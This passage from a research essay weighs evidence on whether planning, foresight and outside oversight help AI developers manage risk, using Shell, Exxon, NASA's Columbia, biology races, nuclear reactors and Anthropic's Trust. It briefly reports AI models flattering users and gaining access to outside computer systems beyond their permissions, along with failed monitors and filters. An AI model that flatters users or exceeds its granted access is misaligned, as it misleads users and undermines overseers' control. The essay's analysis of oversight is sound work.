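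The result also depends on how researchers measured performance. The link was strongest for effectiveness, meaning whether an organisation achieves its goals, and weakest for efficiency. It was also weaker in studies that used more than one source of data. Most studies relied on a single source, typically a survey, and a manager who is proud of the company may overrate both its planning and its results.

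The statistical model that George and colleagues fitted to the 87 correlations shows how much these choices matter. For formal planning at private American companies, it implies roughly these correlations:

| Measure of performance | One source of data | Several sources |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Financial performance | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Efficiency | 0.06 | −0.10 |

The individual figures are imprecise, and the difference between effectiveness and financial performance could be due to chance. But the better data are on the right of the table, while someone who hears that planning "works" is probably imagining the top left.

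Effectiveness also has a weakness as a measure, because it depends on the goals an organisation sets. A company that promises ten improvements and makes all ten looks more effective than one that promises twenty and makes fifteen. Planning may therefore raise measured effectiveness by helping organisations achieve more or by helping them choose goals they can reach.

None of this proves that planning caused the better results, because successful organisations can afford more planners. Journals may also have published too few studies that found no benefit. George and colleagues found clear signs of this problem in one standard test but not in another, so the true average may be below 0.23.

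Other reviews found similar results. Boyd's *Strategic Planning and Financial Performance* (1991) combined 29 samples covering 2,496 organisations and found modest correlations between planning and performance, but also extensive measurement problems. *Meta-analysis of the corporate planning–organizational performance relationship* (2022) covered 183 samples and also found that planning was associated with better performance. The link was stronger for organisations in more uncertain environments, which is evidence against the common objection that planning is useless when the world changes quickly. That is encouraging for AI developers, but the link was also stronger for manufacturers, which most AI developers are not.

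### Can a planning process produce a strategy?

The management scholar Henry Mintzberg is the best-known critic of strategic planning. In *The Fall and Rise of Strategic Planning* (1994), he argued that planning is analysis, which breaks a goal into steps, while a new strategy comes from combining scattered observations into a new idea of what the company should do. No procedure can guarantee that somebody will have that idea. He also objected that planners have to assume the world won't change while they write the plan, and that they often work too far from the people who know the business. He still thought planners could usefully work out the details of a strategy and ask managers awkward questions.

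George and colleagues reply that the critics' claims lack empirical support, since organisations that plan more tend to do better. This is a good answer to the claim that planning is harmful, but a weaker one to Mintzberg's view that strategies come from outside formal planning. If a chief executive thinks of a strategy informally and a formal plan then helps the company carry it out, the company will have both more planning and better results, even though the plan didn't produce the strategy. Mintzberg's view also fits the finding that planning is most strongly linked to reaching goals.

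In long-term risk analysis, a required checklist catches only the dangers that somebody has already put on it, which is why OpenAI's tests missed the flattery in its 2025 GPT-4o update.

Other evidence comes from companies that kept planning, but changed how they did it, after their forecasts had failed. *Strategic planning in a turbulent environment* (Grant, 2003) examines eight of the largest oil companies, whose markets had become far less predictable since the 1970s. Their planning horizons became shorter, the process became less formal, and managers of individual businesses took over much of the work from headquarters. Headquarters set guidelines and demanding performance targets, and the plans coordinated what the businesses wanted to do.

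Grant called this "planned emergence" and saw it as a way to reconcile Mintzberg with his opponents. Managers close to the business developed the strategies, as Mintzberg would have wanted, but they did so within a formal system. This helped companies adapt, but Grant found little innovation or sophisticated analysis in it. His study can't show that planning made these companies successful, because they were already among the largest in the world when he chose them.

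The oil companies' solution can miss long-term risks. A three-year plan is more realistic than a fifteen-year plan, but it leaves out a danger expected in year five. And when each business writes its own plan to meet its own targets, no one may be responsible for a risk to the whole company. An AI developer that copied the oil companies would probably launch its products more smoothly, but it would still need someone else to study the models that come after the next one.

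### Shell and the oil crisis

Shell is the most famous example of a company whose planners saw a crisis coming. Pierre Wack, who led its scenario work in the early 1970s, described this in two 1985 *Harvard Business Review* articles. Shell's managers had spent their careers in an industry where demand grew steadily and supply kept up, and the company assumed in its forecasts that this would continue.

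Wack thought the group's first scenarios were little use for making decisions. They combined high and low values for the obvious uncertainties, which only showed managers that the future was uncertain. Managers already knew that and couldn't do much about it.

The group then separated what was uncertain from what was already nearly certain. It looked at oil from the point of view of the countries that owned it. A country such as Saudi Arabia, which was close to earning more than it could usefully spend, had little reason to keep increasing production, since oil left in the ground might be worth more later. Western demand was still rising. Nobody could say when supply would become tight or what would set off a price rise, but production was very unlikely to keep pace with demand.

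Managers could still treat this as one more opinion. So in 1972 the planners also worked out what would have to happen for the future most managers expected to come true. It required several unlikely conditions at once, which Wack's group called miracles. These included huge new discoveries and producing countries that were content to run down their reserves for the benefit of consumers. If a forecast depends on three independent conditions, each with a 30% chance, it has less than a 3% chance of coming true (0.3³ = 0.027). An executive who finds each condition plausible on its own may not have considered how unlikely they are together.

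After war broke out in the Middle East in October 1973, Arab producers cut their output, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled within months. By Wack's account, Shell's managers recognised more quickly than their competitors that the change would last, and slowed their investment in refineries sooner.

The planners' method deserves some of its reputation. Wack's group argued that the most popular forecast was nearly impossible, a claim that could have proved wrong. That is better evidence of foresight than describing four futures, one of which has a good chance of looking right later. The evidence that the scenarios changed Shell's decisions is much weaker. Wack was writing twelve years later about his own group's success, and we can't know what Shell would have done in 1973 without the scenarios. He also admitted that presenting them was not enough, and that many managers changed their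 behaviour only when the crisis arrived.

Later insiders make more modest claims. Angela Wilkinson and Roland Kupers, who both worked on Shell's scenarios, argue in their 2013 article *Living in the Futures* that scenarios helped mostly by making it acceptable for managers to discuss futures that the official forecast left out. They treat prediction as beside the point and find it hard to trace particular investments to particular scenarios.

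By then, Shell had been using scenarios for more than forty years, far longer than any of OpenAI's long-term safety teams lasted. Wilkinson and Kupers give some practical reasons why the practice survived. The planners chose subjects that executives were already worried about, told stories that people remembered, and connected the work to the company's other strategy processes. Success in 1973 presumably helped too, because it made the unit famous and therefore harder for a new chief executive to close.

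A long-term unit that depends on executives' goodwill to survive has a reason not to upset them too much, but the scenarios they most need to hear may be upsetting. Shell also had a strong reason to act on Wack's warning, because it stood to lose money by ignoring it. Executives face a different choice when their analysts warn of harm to people outside the company, as Exxon's climate researchers did.

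An analyst at an AI company could still use the list of miracles. The analyst could ask executives who expect a model to be safe to launch next autumn to write down what has to go right first. For example, they might write that the new monitoring system has to work, the model has to gain no unexpected skill at hacking, and two engineers have to be free from March. Arguing about that list is easier than arguing about a forecast, because the executives wrote the assumptions themselves.

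Scenario planning may also work differently when several organisations do it together. The World Economic Forum (2023) describes research on organisations that planned jointly for the uncertainty of Brexit. Participants noticed things they would have missed alone. They also came to believe that together they could influence some developments they had previously thought were outside their control.

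This is relevant to AI developers because each tends to treat its rivals' speed as something it can't change. Karnofsky's case against a unilateral pause rests partly on the belief that some competitors would exploit it, and a joint exercise might show whether they would. But companies could leave such an exercise feeling more able to influence the race and still carry on racing.

### Preparedness at 83 companies

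The most ambitious attempt to measure the benefits of foresight is Rohrbeck and Kum's *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance* (2018). They surveyed large European companies in 2008, compared how much foresight each company did with how much it needed, and looked up the companies' results in 2015.

Rohrbeck and Kum measured what a company did by asking one of its managers 35 questions, answered on a five-point scale, about how the company noticed change, worked out what the change meant, and tried out a response. They averaged the answers for each activity, converted each average to a level from 1 to 4, and gave the company its lowest level, reasoning that the weakest activity limits the whole process. They measured need with ten questions about how complex and how volatile the company's surroundings were, and used the higher of the two levels.

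| Category | Foresight compared with need | Average profitability in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilant | Same level | 16% |
| Neurotic | Higher | About 10% |
| Vulnerable | One level lower | About 10% |
| In danger | Two or more levels lower | About 9% |

This scoring has some odd effects. A company with averages of 3.9, 3.9 and 2.9 gets level 2, while a company with 3.0 on all three gets level 3. A company in a quiet industry can be "vigilant" while doing little foresight. About 30 of the 83 companies were vigilant, but only about 24 had reached level 3 or 4, so at least six of the vigilant ones had a low level of foresight that happened to suit their surroundings. The study therefore doesn't show that more foresight is better, and companies with more than they needed did badly.

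Vigilant companies made up 63% of the most profitable fifth of companies in their industries, but only 24% of the least profitable fifth. The market value of vigilant companies grew by 75% between 2008 and 2015, compared with an average of 25%.

Rohrbeck and Kum describe these differences as 33% higher profitability and 200% higher growth in market value. Both figures are correct, but they make the differences sound larger than they are. The vigilant companies' profitability was four percentage points above the industry average of 12%. A company worth €100 million in 2008 would have been worth €175 million in 2015 if it grew like the vigilant companies, and €125 million if it grew like the average one. The vigilant company would therefore be worth 40% more in 2015, having grown about 8% a year instead of 3%. That would still be an extraordinary return on spending for a few analysts and some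 workshops, which is one reason to doubt that foresight caused all of it.

### Why the difference may be too large

Rohrbeck and Kum invited 467 companies. Of these, 135 replied, 83 gave usable answers, 70 had profit figures for 2015, and 42 had market values. So the result for market value is based on 9% of the companies invited. Companies that answer a long questionnaire about foresight, partly to receive a report comparing them with others, may be better organised than those that don't.

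The companies that dropped out later are a more serious problem. The study began with about 30 vigilant companies, but the percentages in Rohrbeck and Kum's analysis of which companies rose or fell within their industries imply that it included only 20 of them. Some of the other ten were probably among the 13 companies without profit figures. Rivals may have bought them, or they may have failed.

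An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose foresight leads companies to make bold bets. Of 20 companies with good foresight, 15 succeed and earn 16%, while five lose 20% and disappear. Another 20 companies without foresight all survive and earn 10%. A researcher who looks only at the survivors would conclude that foresight raises profits from 10% to 16%. With the five failures included, the companies with foresight earned an average of 7%. The bias could also run the other way if most of the companies that disappeared were badly prepared.

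The sample was also small, but chance alone seems unlikely to produce the main result. Rohrbeck and Kum list ten vigilant companies among the most profitable, which implies that group had about 16 companies in total. If the least profitable group had four vigilant companies out of 17, chance alone would favour the vigilant companies this strongly only about 3% of the time.

But Rohrbeck and Kum didn't use a test of this kind. They called any difference of more than 15% significant, and with groups of this size, chance would produce a gap of more than 15 percentage points about 30% of the time. Their weaker findings may therefore be noise, and it would be a mistake to close a foresight unit because of them. For example, neurotic companies lost 6% of their market value, the worst result of any category, but there were only about 13 of them, and perhaps half were listed on a stock exchange.

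Surprisingly, the most profitable companies in 2008 were on average less prepared than the least profitable ones. Rohrbeck and Kum suggest that successful companies saw no need to prepare. If so, a foresight unit may be easiest to close in a good year. Rohrbeck and Kum also argue, reasonably, that if vigilant companies had simply been better run, they should have been more profitable in 2008 as well.

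However, it creates another problem, because companies that start near the bottom have more room to rise. If profits were pure luck, a company in the bottom fifth would have an 80% chance of moving up, while a company in the top fifth could only stay there or fall. Some of the vigilant companies' improvement may just be recovery from a bad 2008, when the financial crisis hurt many companies. Luck can't fully explain the improvement, because it would return weak companies to the average, not put them ahead of everyone else. But a new chief executive hired to rescue a struggling company might set up a foresight unit, cut costs and replace half the managers, and the study would count any resulting improvement as an effect of foresight.

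Rohrbeck and Kum also looked for signs that foresight had led to better decisions. One example was a carmaker that had made foresight part of its strategy process and moved early into electric motors and car-sharing. But they searched only among companies that fitted their prediction, so a vigilant company that lost money would not have appeared.

In one of the unsuccessful cases, an aircraft manufacturer did market research but had no systematic way to use the findings in its strategic decisions. Its foresight produced little beyond a record of the research. Its products were old and it kept losing market share. The company could still have scored fairly well on a survey that measured only whether it studied the future.

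Companies in the study whose foresight suited their surroundings probably did somewhat better afterwards, and foresight may have been part of the reason. The study doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much it helped. EDHEC, a business school, says the study clearly shows that companies benefit a great deal from preparing for the future, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

### Profit and harm to other people

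Even a perfect study of how foresight affects profits would not show whether it makes a company safer for everyone else. Suppose a safeguard would cost an AI company 4 and prevent an expected loss of 1 to the company and 20 to people outside it. A company that plans well but cares only about profit will assess the safeguard correctly and decide not to build it. Better foresight would make that decision more reliable. If the executives gave harm to outsiders even a fifth of its full weight, the safeguard would be worth 1 + 4 = 5 to them and they would build it. Analysts can estimate the loss to outsiders, but they can't set the weight executives give it.

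The strongest finding in the planning research is that companies that plan formally are more likely to reach their goals, whatever those goals are. If a company's main goal is to launch a better model every few weeks, good planning may speed up launches and leave less time for anything else. The evidence modestly supports including safety work in the plan, with dates and owners, as Anthropic does in its Roadmap, but it gives no reason to expect that a company that plans well in general will also be careful.

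Profit is a poor measure of how well a company prepares for rare disasters. A company that ignores a small yearly risk of catastrophe will usually get through seven years without one, and it will have saved the cost of preparing. In a study like Rohrbeck and Kum's, it would probably look better managed than a company that had prepared.

Seven years is also a long time to wait for an answer in AI. Seven years before late 2026, OpenAI had not released GPT-3. A developer could learn something sooner by running its own trial. For example, it could pick 20 of 40 upcoming projects at random and have those teams spend a day on scenarios before they settle their plans. After six months, someone who didn't know which teams had done the exercise could count how many in each group had started a safeguard early, changed a design or dropped a risky feature.

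Such a trial would measure decisions, which are closer than profit to what matters here. Influence is hard to judge from outside because outsiders don't know what the company would have done without the analysis. Choosing the teams at random would solve this, since the other 20 teams would show roughly what would have happened. The trial wouldn't show whether the changes made anyone safer, and with only 20 teams in each group, it could miss a real but modest effect.

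## What happened in other industries when risk analysis met commercial pressure?

Shell's planners warned of a danger to Shell, while Exxon's scientists, in the same decade, warned their executives of a danger that would fall mostly on other people. Researchers can now compare Exxon's forecasts with forty years of temperature records. In 2003, NASA lost a space shuttle after managers turned down engineers' requests for information. NASA had no customers to lose, but its funders in Washington were watching a launch date. The Exxon and NASA cases are famous because they ended badly, so they can show how analysis loses influence but not how often. Studies of many laboratories and nuclear reactors are better evidence on whether competition makes people less careful.

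### Exxon's accurate forecasts

In July 1977, the Exxon scientist James Black briefed the company's management committee on the greenhouse effect. One of his graphs showed carbon dioxide making the Earth hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years. Exxon then funded its own research. It equipped a supertanker to measure carbon dioxide in the air and ocean, and its scientists built climate models, usually with academics.

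Exxon's climate research reached people who made decisions. In 1981, its scientists forecast global warming as part of the Corporate Planning Department's work on future technology. The next year, their forecast appeared in a confidential briefing that circulated widely among managers.

*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared the company's forecasts with the temperatures that followed, up to 2019. The researchers searched 32 internal documents and 72 journal articles by company scientists and found 16 temperature projections made between 1977 and 2003. Twelve came from models that the company's scientists had built or run, and the other four came from outside research that they had passed on.

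A projection counted as accurate if statistical uncertainty could explain the gap between predicted and actual warming. Ten of the 16 projections were accurate, two were too high and four were too low. When Supran and colleagues allowed for differences between the carbon dioxide levels Exxon had assumed and the actual levels, 12 were accurate. On average, Exxon's scientists predicted 0.20°C of warming per decade, and independent scientists of the time predicted 0.19°C.

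This test is easier to pass with a vague forecast, because a wide margin of error covers more outcomes. Supran and colleagues therefore also gave each projection a *skill score*, which compares its errors with the errors of assuming no warming at all:

skill = 1 − (typical error of the projection ÷ typical error of assuming no change)

If a projection was for 1.0°C of warming and the temperature rises steadily by 0.8°C, the projection is off by 0.2°C at the end, while an assumption of no change is off by 0.8°C. The projection's error is 75% smaller, so its skill score is 75%. The company's projections averaged 67%, compared with 69% for 18 projections by academic and government scientists. The 1982 briefing's forecast scored 82%, although it narrowly failed the first test.

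Two of the three researchers have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, and the Rockefeller Family Fund helped fund Supran and colleagues. These interests might have affected which public statements they chose to compare with the forecasts. This is less of a concern for the scores, because anyone can recalculate them from public documents.

### What Exxon did with them

Exxon cut the programme back in the early 1980s as oil prices fell, ending the tanker measurements and keeping a smaller effort in climate modelling. The documents that Supran and colleagues found fit this history. The seven internal memos with projections date from 1977 to 1985, and the five journal papers with projections date from 1985 to 2003. Later memos may not have become public, but the pattern is what one would expect if the scientists had stopped briefing executives and kept writing for other scientists.

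In public, Exxon mostly expressed doubt. A 1988 internal memo proposed to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. In 2000, the chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that science could not yet support reasonable predictions. His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that nobody really knew how the effects of carbon dioxide would differ between 450 and 600 parts per million. Exxon had forecast in 1982 that the higher level would cause 1.3°C more warming.

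The company's scientists reported an uncertainty of about 21% either way, close to the 16% that independent scientists reported. All of the company's projections ruled out zero human-caused warming.

ExxonMobil, formerly Exxon, replies that people who say "Exxon knew" have drawn the wrong conclusions. It points out that its scientists published their research openly, and that in 2019 a New York judge cleared it of misleading investors. Open publication is a good answer to the charge that Exxon hid its science, but it doesn't explain why executives contradicted the published papers. The court case concerned how the company had accounted for the future costs of climate regulation, not what it did with its research in the 1980s.

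The research seems to have had some influence. The *Los Angeles Times* reported in 2015 that researchers at Exxon's Canadian subsidiary had studied how warming would affect its Arctic operations, for example by lengthening the drilling season and thawing the ground under its pipelines. So the company could use climate science when its own equipment was at risk, but the science had much less effect on decisions in which most of the harm would fall on outsiders.

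Exxon's executives could also have made Karnofsky's argument against a unilateral pause, since other companies would have sold the oil that Exxon left in the ground. That is a fair defence of continuing to produce oil but a poor one of the public statements, because Exxon could have described its scientists' findings accurately without losing sales to rivals. However, an accurate account might have brought regulation sooner, which would have given a company that cared only about profit a reason not to provide one.

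At Exxon, the papers kept appearing for two decades after the company cut the programme. An AI developer's published safety research is therefore weak evidence that anyone inside is acting on it.

### NASA's countdown

NASA launched the space shuttle Columbia on January 16, 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. The shuttle stayed in orbit for sixteen days with a hole in the wing that nobody had seen. On February 1, hot gas entered the hole as Columbia re-entered the atmosphere, and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

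Before the Columbia accident in 2003, NASA was trying to launch Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, by February 19, 2004. The station was far over budget, and the White House and Congress had put the agency "on probation", according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (quoted in World Socialist Web Site, 2003). If NASA couldn't keep to its schedule and budget, it risked having to stop building the station early. The board called the launch date an "artificial requirement". Meeting it would have taken ten shuttle flights in less than sixteen months. NASA sent its managers a screensaver that counted down to the launch.

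The schedule was already tight when foam from the same part of the tank hit one of Atlantis's boosters in October 2002. Managers decided not to classify this as an anomaly that engineers had to resolve before the shuttle flew again. They asked for a study of the cause, but its deadline was extended until after Columbia's planned landing.

The deadline can't fully explain that decision. Foam had been falling off shuttle fuel tanks since the first flight in 1981, and every shuttle it hit had come home. Managers had come to see the damage as something to repair between flights. Levinthal and March describe this way of learning from a run of good luck, which can happen without a deadline. But the deadline made the managers' view harder to question, because a serious investigation of the foam could have grounded the fleet and delayed Node 2.

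People at NASA also disagreed about whether the pressure existed. Harold Gehman, the retired admiral who led the investigation, said that every manager denied any schedule pressure, while ordinary workers all reported a lot of it (Cowing, 2003, *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report*). Both groups may have been honest, because a manager who sets a date thinks of it as a goal and seldom sees what an engineer leaves out to meet it. An AI company will therefore learn little from asking its executives whether launches are hurting its risk analysis.

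### Three requests for pictures

Engineers saw the foam strike on film the day after the launch, but the film was too blurred to show the damage. The American military could have tried to photograph the wing in orbit. Engineers asked for pictures three times, each time through a different person, but none of the requests followed the official procedure.

Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the flight, tried to find out who needed the pictures but found nobody with a formal requirement for them. The request to the military ended on the seventh day of the flight. The engineers assessing the damage then learned that they would have to show a "mandatory" need. They could do that only if they knew the damage might be serious, which they needed the pictures to find out.

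The board pointed out that this reversed NASA's usual rule. Engineers normally had to show that the shuttle was safe before a launch, but during this flight they had to show that it was unsafe. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead, so a gap in the evidence is a reason to stop and investigate, whereas NASA treated it as a reason not to.

Managers also had another reason for refusing to get pictures: they believed the crew couldn't repair a badly damaged wing. But the board later found that NASA might have been able to send Atlantis to rescue the crew if it had discovered the hole early in the flight. The rescue would have been difficult and dangerous, and nobody had studied it because nobody in charge thought Columbia was in danger.

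OpenAI's testers were in a similar position in April 2025, when they thought an update to GPT-4o felt slightly off but had no test to prove it. In both cases, people with relevant experience had a specific worry, and the organisation treated a lack of measurements as reassuring. A company can guard against this at little expense by letting its analysts order a test, or use a set amount of computing power on one, without first proving that it will find something.

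### An authority with no launch to protect

The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia wrote that NASA's management practices were "as much a cause of the accident as the foam" that struck the shuttle's wing, in a summary published by Spaceflight Now. The shuttle programme's managers were responsible for its schedule and budget, but they also controlled its technical requirements and could waive them. Much of the safety staff depended on the programme for funding.

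Suppose a part fails inspection, and replacing it would take three weeks. A programme manager who refuses to waive the requirement delays a schedule that the manager's bosses are watching. The board therefore recommended an independent technical authority that would own the requirements, approve or refuse every waiver, and decide which faults counted as anomalies. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or programme cost.

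This goes further than the separate teams that AI developers have tried. OpenAI's Superalignment team was separate but didn't control its own computing power. The company has since put research and safety under one head, Mia Glaese, whose position is much like that of NASA's programme managers.

Independent engineers may also ask for too many delays, because they lose nothing from them. The board accepted this risk for a vehicle that could kill its crew, and it left disputes between the authority and the programme for someone at the top of the organisation to settle.

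### Did the independence last?

NASA accepted the recommendation and gave selected engineers, working under its chief engineer and outside the shuttle programme, the power to decide technical questions. In 2006, it moved much of this authority to the engineering departments of its field centres. Those departments were still outside the programme's chain of command, but they were closer to its daily work than headquarters was.

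The new structure didn't remove the pressure to launch. In 2005, the group that checked NASA's preparations for flying again accepted NASA's plan for the technical authority, but seven members added their own critical statement. NASA had kept announcing launch dates a few months away and then missing them. Engineers chose repairs they could finish by the next date, and many said later that they would have worked differently if they had known the shuttles would stay on the ground for more than two years. An AI company that always has a launch a few weeks away could make the same mistake for years, choosing fixes it can finish before the next launch.

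By 2006, NASA was "again … under dangerous pressure to fly", according to *NASA Propelled by Schedule Pressure, Report Says*, this time to finish the International Space Station by 2010. It had again delivered a redesigned fuel tank to the launch site before it finished testing it, although managers insisted that they would delay the launch if the tests went badly.

That summer, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching Discovery until engineers had redesigned another part of the tank's foam. The agency's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. The two officials recorded their objections but didn't appeal, because the crew could take shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery launched on July 4 and returned safely, but this doesn't show that Griffin was right, since even risky flights usually return safely.

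Three years after the accident, the two officers could not make NASA delay the launch, but their objection reached the person in charge, who had to answer it in public, and the crew had a plan in case the officers were right. In 2003, the engineers' concern had not got past middle management.

### Races among biologists

The Exxon and NASA cases can't show whether competition itself makes people careless. This is hard to test because careless organisations may also be attracted to competitive work. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) examines the question in structural biology, a field well suited to testing it. Structural biologists work out the shapes of proteins, often by firing X-rays at crystals of them, and the first team to publish a shape gets more credit than later ones. The results go into a public database with objective measures of quality, such as how much detail the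 X-ray data contain and how well the finished shape fits those data.

Hill and Stein counted a race when one team released a structure after another team had already submitted a nearly identical one. This happened for about 8% of the structures from ordinary laboratories. Counting this way misses races in which the slower team was still far from finishing, so most of the study instead uses each protein's *potential*, a prediction of how often other scientists would cite its structure. Hill and Stein based this prediction on facts known in advance, such as the organism the protein came from and how many papers already discussed it. They expected the proteins with the highest potential to attract the most rivals.

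Proteins near the top of the scale of promise (the 90th percentile) were about 60% more likely to be in a race than those near the bottom (the 10th). Scientists finished the more promising proteins about two and a half months sooner, against a baseline of about 22 months, and the resulting structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality follows a bell curve, that difference would move a structure from the middle of the range to about the bottom quarter.

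The recorded races can't explain a difference that large. The promising proteins were in a race only 3.8 percentage points more often, so if those extra races had caused the whole drop, each would have lowered quality by more than 17 standard deviations, which is implausible. The scientists must also have hurried because of rivals missing from the data, or something other than competition lowered the quality.

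Hill and Stein checked whether the results arose because promising proteins are harder to work with. They adjusted for protein size, which predicts difficulty well, and the effect on quality shrank by only about 10%. They also compared projects by the same lead scientist. The promising ones were still lower in quality, by about half a standard deviation, but the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant.

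The study's best comparison uses *structural genomics* groups, which governments fund to map many kinds of protein. These groups care less about publishing first, and only 19% of their structures appeared with a journal article, compared with 83% of other groups' structures. Their quality fell less as a protein's potential rose, and they spent slightly longer on the promising proteins. If promising proteins were simply harder to map, quality should have fallen just as much for these groups. They also worked on simpler proteins overall, so the comparison isn't perfect.

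These groups were on average more than a year faster than the competing laboratories, partly because they often didn't write a paper. Fast work was therefore not always poor, but quality suffered when scientists spent less time than a project needed because someone else might finish first. In a survey experiment, Hill and Stein told some researchers that an imagined project was very competitive, and these researchers expected to work faster and do fewer quality checks.

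The prize for winning doesn't have to be enormous to make competitors hurry. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that teams who lost a race were only 2.6% less likely to publish their work, although they got less attention for it. An AI company that launches second also keeps most of its customers, but it may still hurry.

Other scientists eventually repaired most of the damage by solving the same protein structures again, which Hill and Stein estimate has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971. It would have been cheaper for the first team to take its time, but the low-quality structures put no one in danger. A developer that releases a model's weights too early can't fix the mistake by releasing a better model later.

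### Reactors that stayed safe

From the late 1990s, American states opened their electricity markets to competition, and price-regulated utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent companies. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to cut costs. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared how several measures of safety changed at the reactors that were sold and at those that weren't.

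Suppose emergency shutdowns fell from 1.0 to 0.6 a year at the reactors that utilities sold, and from 1.0 to 0.7 at the rest. This method would attribute a fall of 0.1 to the sales, because shutdowns also fell by 0.3 at the reactors that weren't sold. It works only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the sales. Hausman found that safety improved after the sales and that the reactors also produced more electricity.

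The improvement is in doubt. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of emergency shutdowns and corrected what they saw as problems in the data and method. The effect became much smaller, and was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Neither result supports the fear that safety would get worse. *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (Hausman, 2014), a summary for general readers, also makes a more cautious claim, that safety had not fallen and may have risen. But emergency shutdowns are only a rough guide to the chance of a catastrophe, and no American reactor has had a meltdown since the sales.

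Competition may have left reactor safety unharmed because it made shutdowns very expensive for owners. A reactor costs almost as much when it is off as when it is running. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells power at $50 per megawatt-hour loses $1.2 million in sales for every day it is off. If skipping some maintenance saves $5 million but adds a 20% chance of a 30-day shutdown, the expected loss is 0.2 × $36 million = $7.2 million, so the owner does the maintenance. A price-regulated utility might have passed much of that loss on to its customers.

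There is evidence that the new owners responded to this incentive. According to *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019), Davis and Wolfram found in 2012 that reactors which changed hands ran much closer to full capacity than those that stayed with their utilities, mostly because they had fewer and shorter outages. Good maintenance also benefits the neighbours, because it prevents some serious accidents as well as shutdowns, but owners pay for it to avoid losing sales.

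The incentive depends on the owner expecting future profits from the plant. Hausman noted that many American reactors were ageing and that some might struggle to stay profitable. An owner who expects to close a reactor in two years has less reason to pay for maintenance that would prevent a shutdown in the third year.

Federal inspectors also work at every American nuclear plant, and the regulator can order a reactor to shut down. Wolak and Taylor, who studied nuclear power for lessons on regulating banks, give much of the credit to the industry's own Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which monitors plants closely and gives their owners strong reasons to reduce risk. They also warn that competitive electricity markets create new conflicts between safety and profit, and that regulation might have to change.

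Finally, small failures at a reactor are easy to see. When a reactor shuts down in an emergency, the operator has to report it, the regulator counts it, and the owner loses money that day. Managers can learn from dozens of minor events without waiting for a meltdown.

### Where AI developers stand

Biologists and reactor owners also compete differently. Reactor owners all sell the same electricity, so none gains by generating it first. Biologists get less attention for their work if they finish second. AI developers compete on price and reliability, like reactor owners, but they also race, like biologists. When the most capable model changes about every seven weeks, a company that spends two more months on checks may launch a model that is already behind.

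AI developers have the same financial incentive as reactor owners only when a danger also makes the product worse, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra. A model that helps someone plan a biological attack can keep serving millions of other customers. A reactor's owner loses money within hours of a fault, but an AI company would lose nothing until an attack happened, after which it might face lawsuits and lose its reputation.

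AI developers mostly don't face strong regulation. In the United States, a company needs a federal licence to run a nuclear reactor but not to train or release an AI model, and no inspectors work permanently at AI developers' offices with the power to stop a training run.

A reactor's owner will notice if it shuts down, but AI failures vary in how visible they are. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, but Anthropic took about three months to discover that its models had gained access to outside computer systems in April 2026. The company's weapons filters were also off on the contractors' platforms for almost a year.

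Developers could change this condition without waiting for a law. A company could count every time a model goes beyond its permissions, a monitor fails or a filter turns out to be off, and publish the totals each month. Analysts would have a record of small failures, and executives would see the figures rise well before a serious accident. The nuclear industry's count works partly because an owner can't hide a shutdown from the people who buy the electricity. An AI company could lower its count by looking less carefully for failures, so someone whose pay doesn't depend on the total would have to do the counting.

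## Can boards, outside reviewers and law hold these arrangements in place?

A company can undo any arrangement it made by itself. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, OpenAI reorganised its risk teams and Exxon cut its climate research, all without needing outside permission. A duty to an outside party is harder to drop. If a law requires a yearly risk assessment and a manager cancels it to free up staff for a launch, a regulator can see that it is missing. A law can also place the same burden on every competitor at once.

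Suppose two companies are each considering a safeguard that would delay a launch by a month. The delay costs 2, and a company that delays alone loses another 4 in sales to its rival. Each company values the reduction in its own accident risk at 3. A company acting alone would pay 6 for a benefit worth 3, so neither adopts the safeguard. If both have to delay, neither loses sales to the other, and each pays 2 for the same benefit.

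Once the rule exists, though, a company that secretly breaks it saves the 2, takes 4 in sales from its rival and gives up only the 3, for a net gain of 3. If inspectors catch 30% of breaches, the penalty has to exceed 10 to make breaking the rule unprofitable on average. The rule therefore needs someone who can check compliance and a penalty large enough to deter breaches.

### What Anthropic's Trust can do

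The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the nearest thing to an outside check within Anthropic's own structure. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy gives it these powers:

| Power | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Approves | The choice of outside reviewers; any Risk Report that justifies going ahead largely because rivals' models pose similar dangers |
| May request | A public or private outside review of all or part of a Risk Report |
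| Receives | Each completed Risk Report, the executives' decision and the staff's criticism; regular briefings on training, tests and safeguards |
| Advises on | Changes to the policy, which the board approves |

For an ordinary launch, the Trust hears about the decision after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have made it, and the policy gives the Trust no power to block the launch. Its power to request a review may be more useful, because the Trust can use it even if Anthropic hasn't found that a model has crossed the automated-research threshold. Without such a request, Anthropic needs a full outside review only if a model is past that threshold and the report on it is heavily redacted. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and in August 2026 it thought none had.

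The trustees got this power only in April 2026, along with the regular briefings and the right to approve reviewers, according to Anthropic's list of policy changes. They still depend on the company, because they can hardly ask for a review of a danger that nobody has mentioned to them, and they can reject the reviewers Anthropic chooses but can't appoint their own. Anthropic could fix the problem with appointments by letting the Trust draw up the list of reviewers.

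### How staff can report a breach

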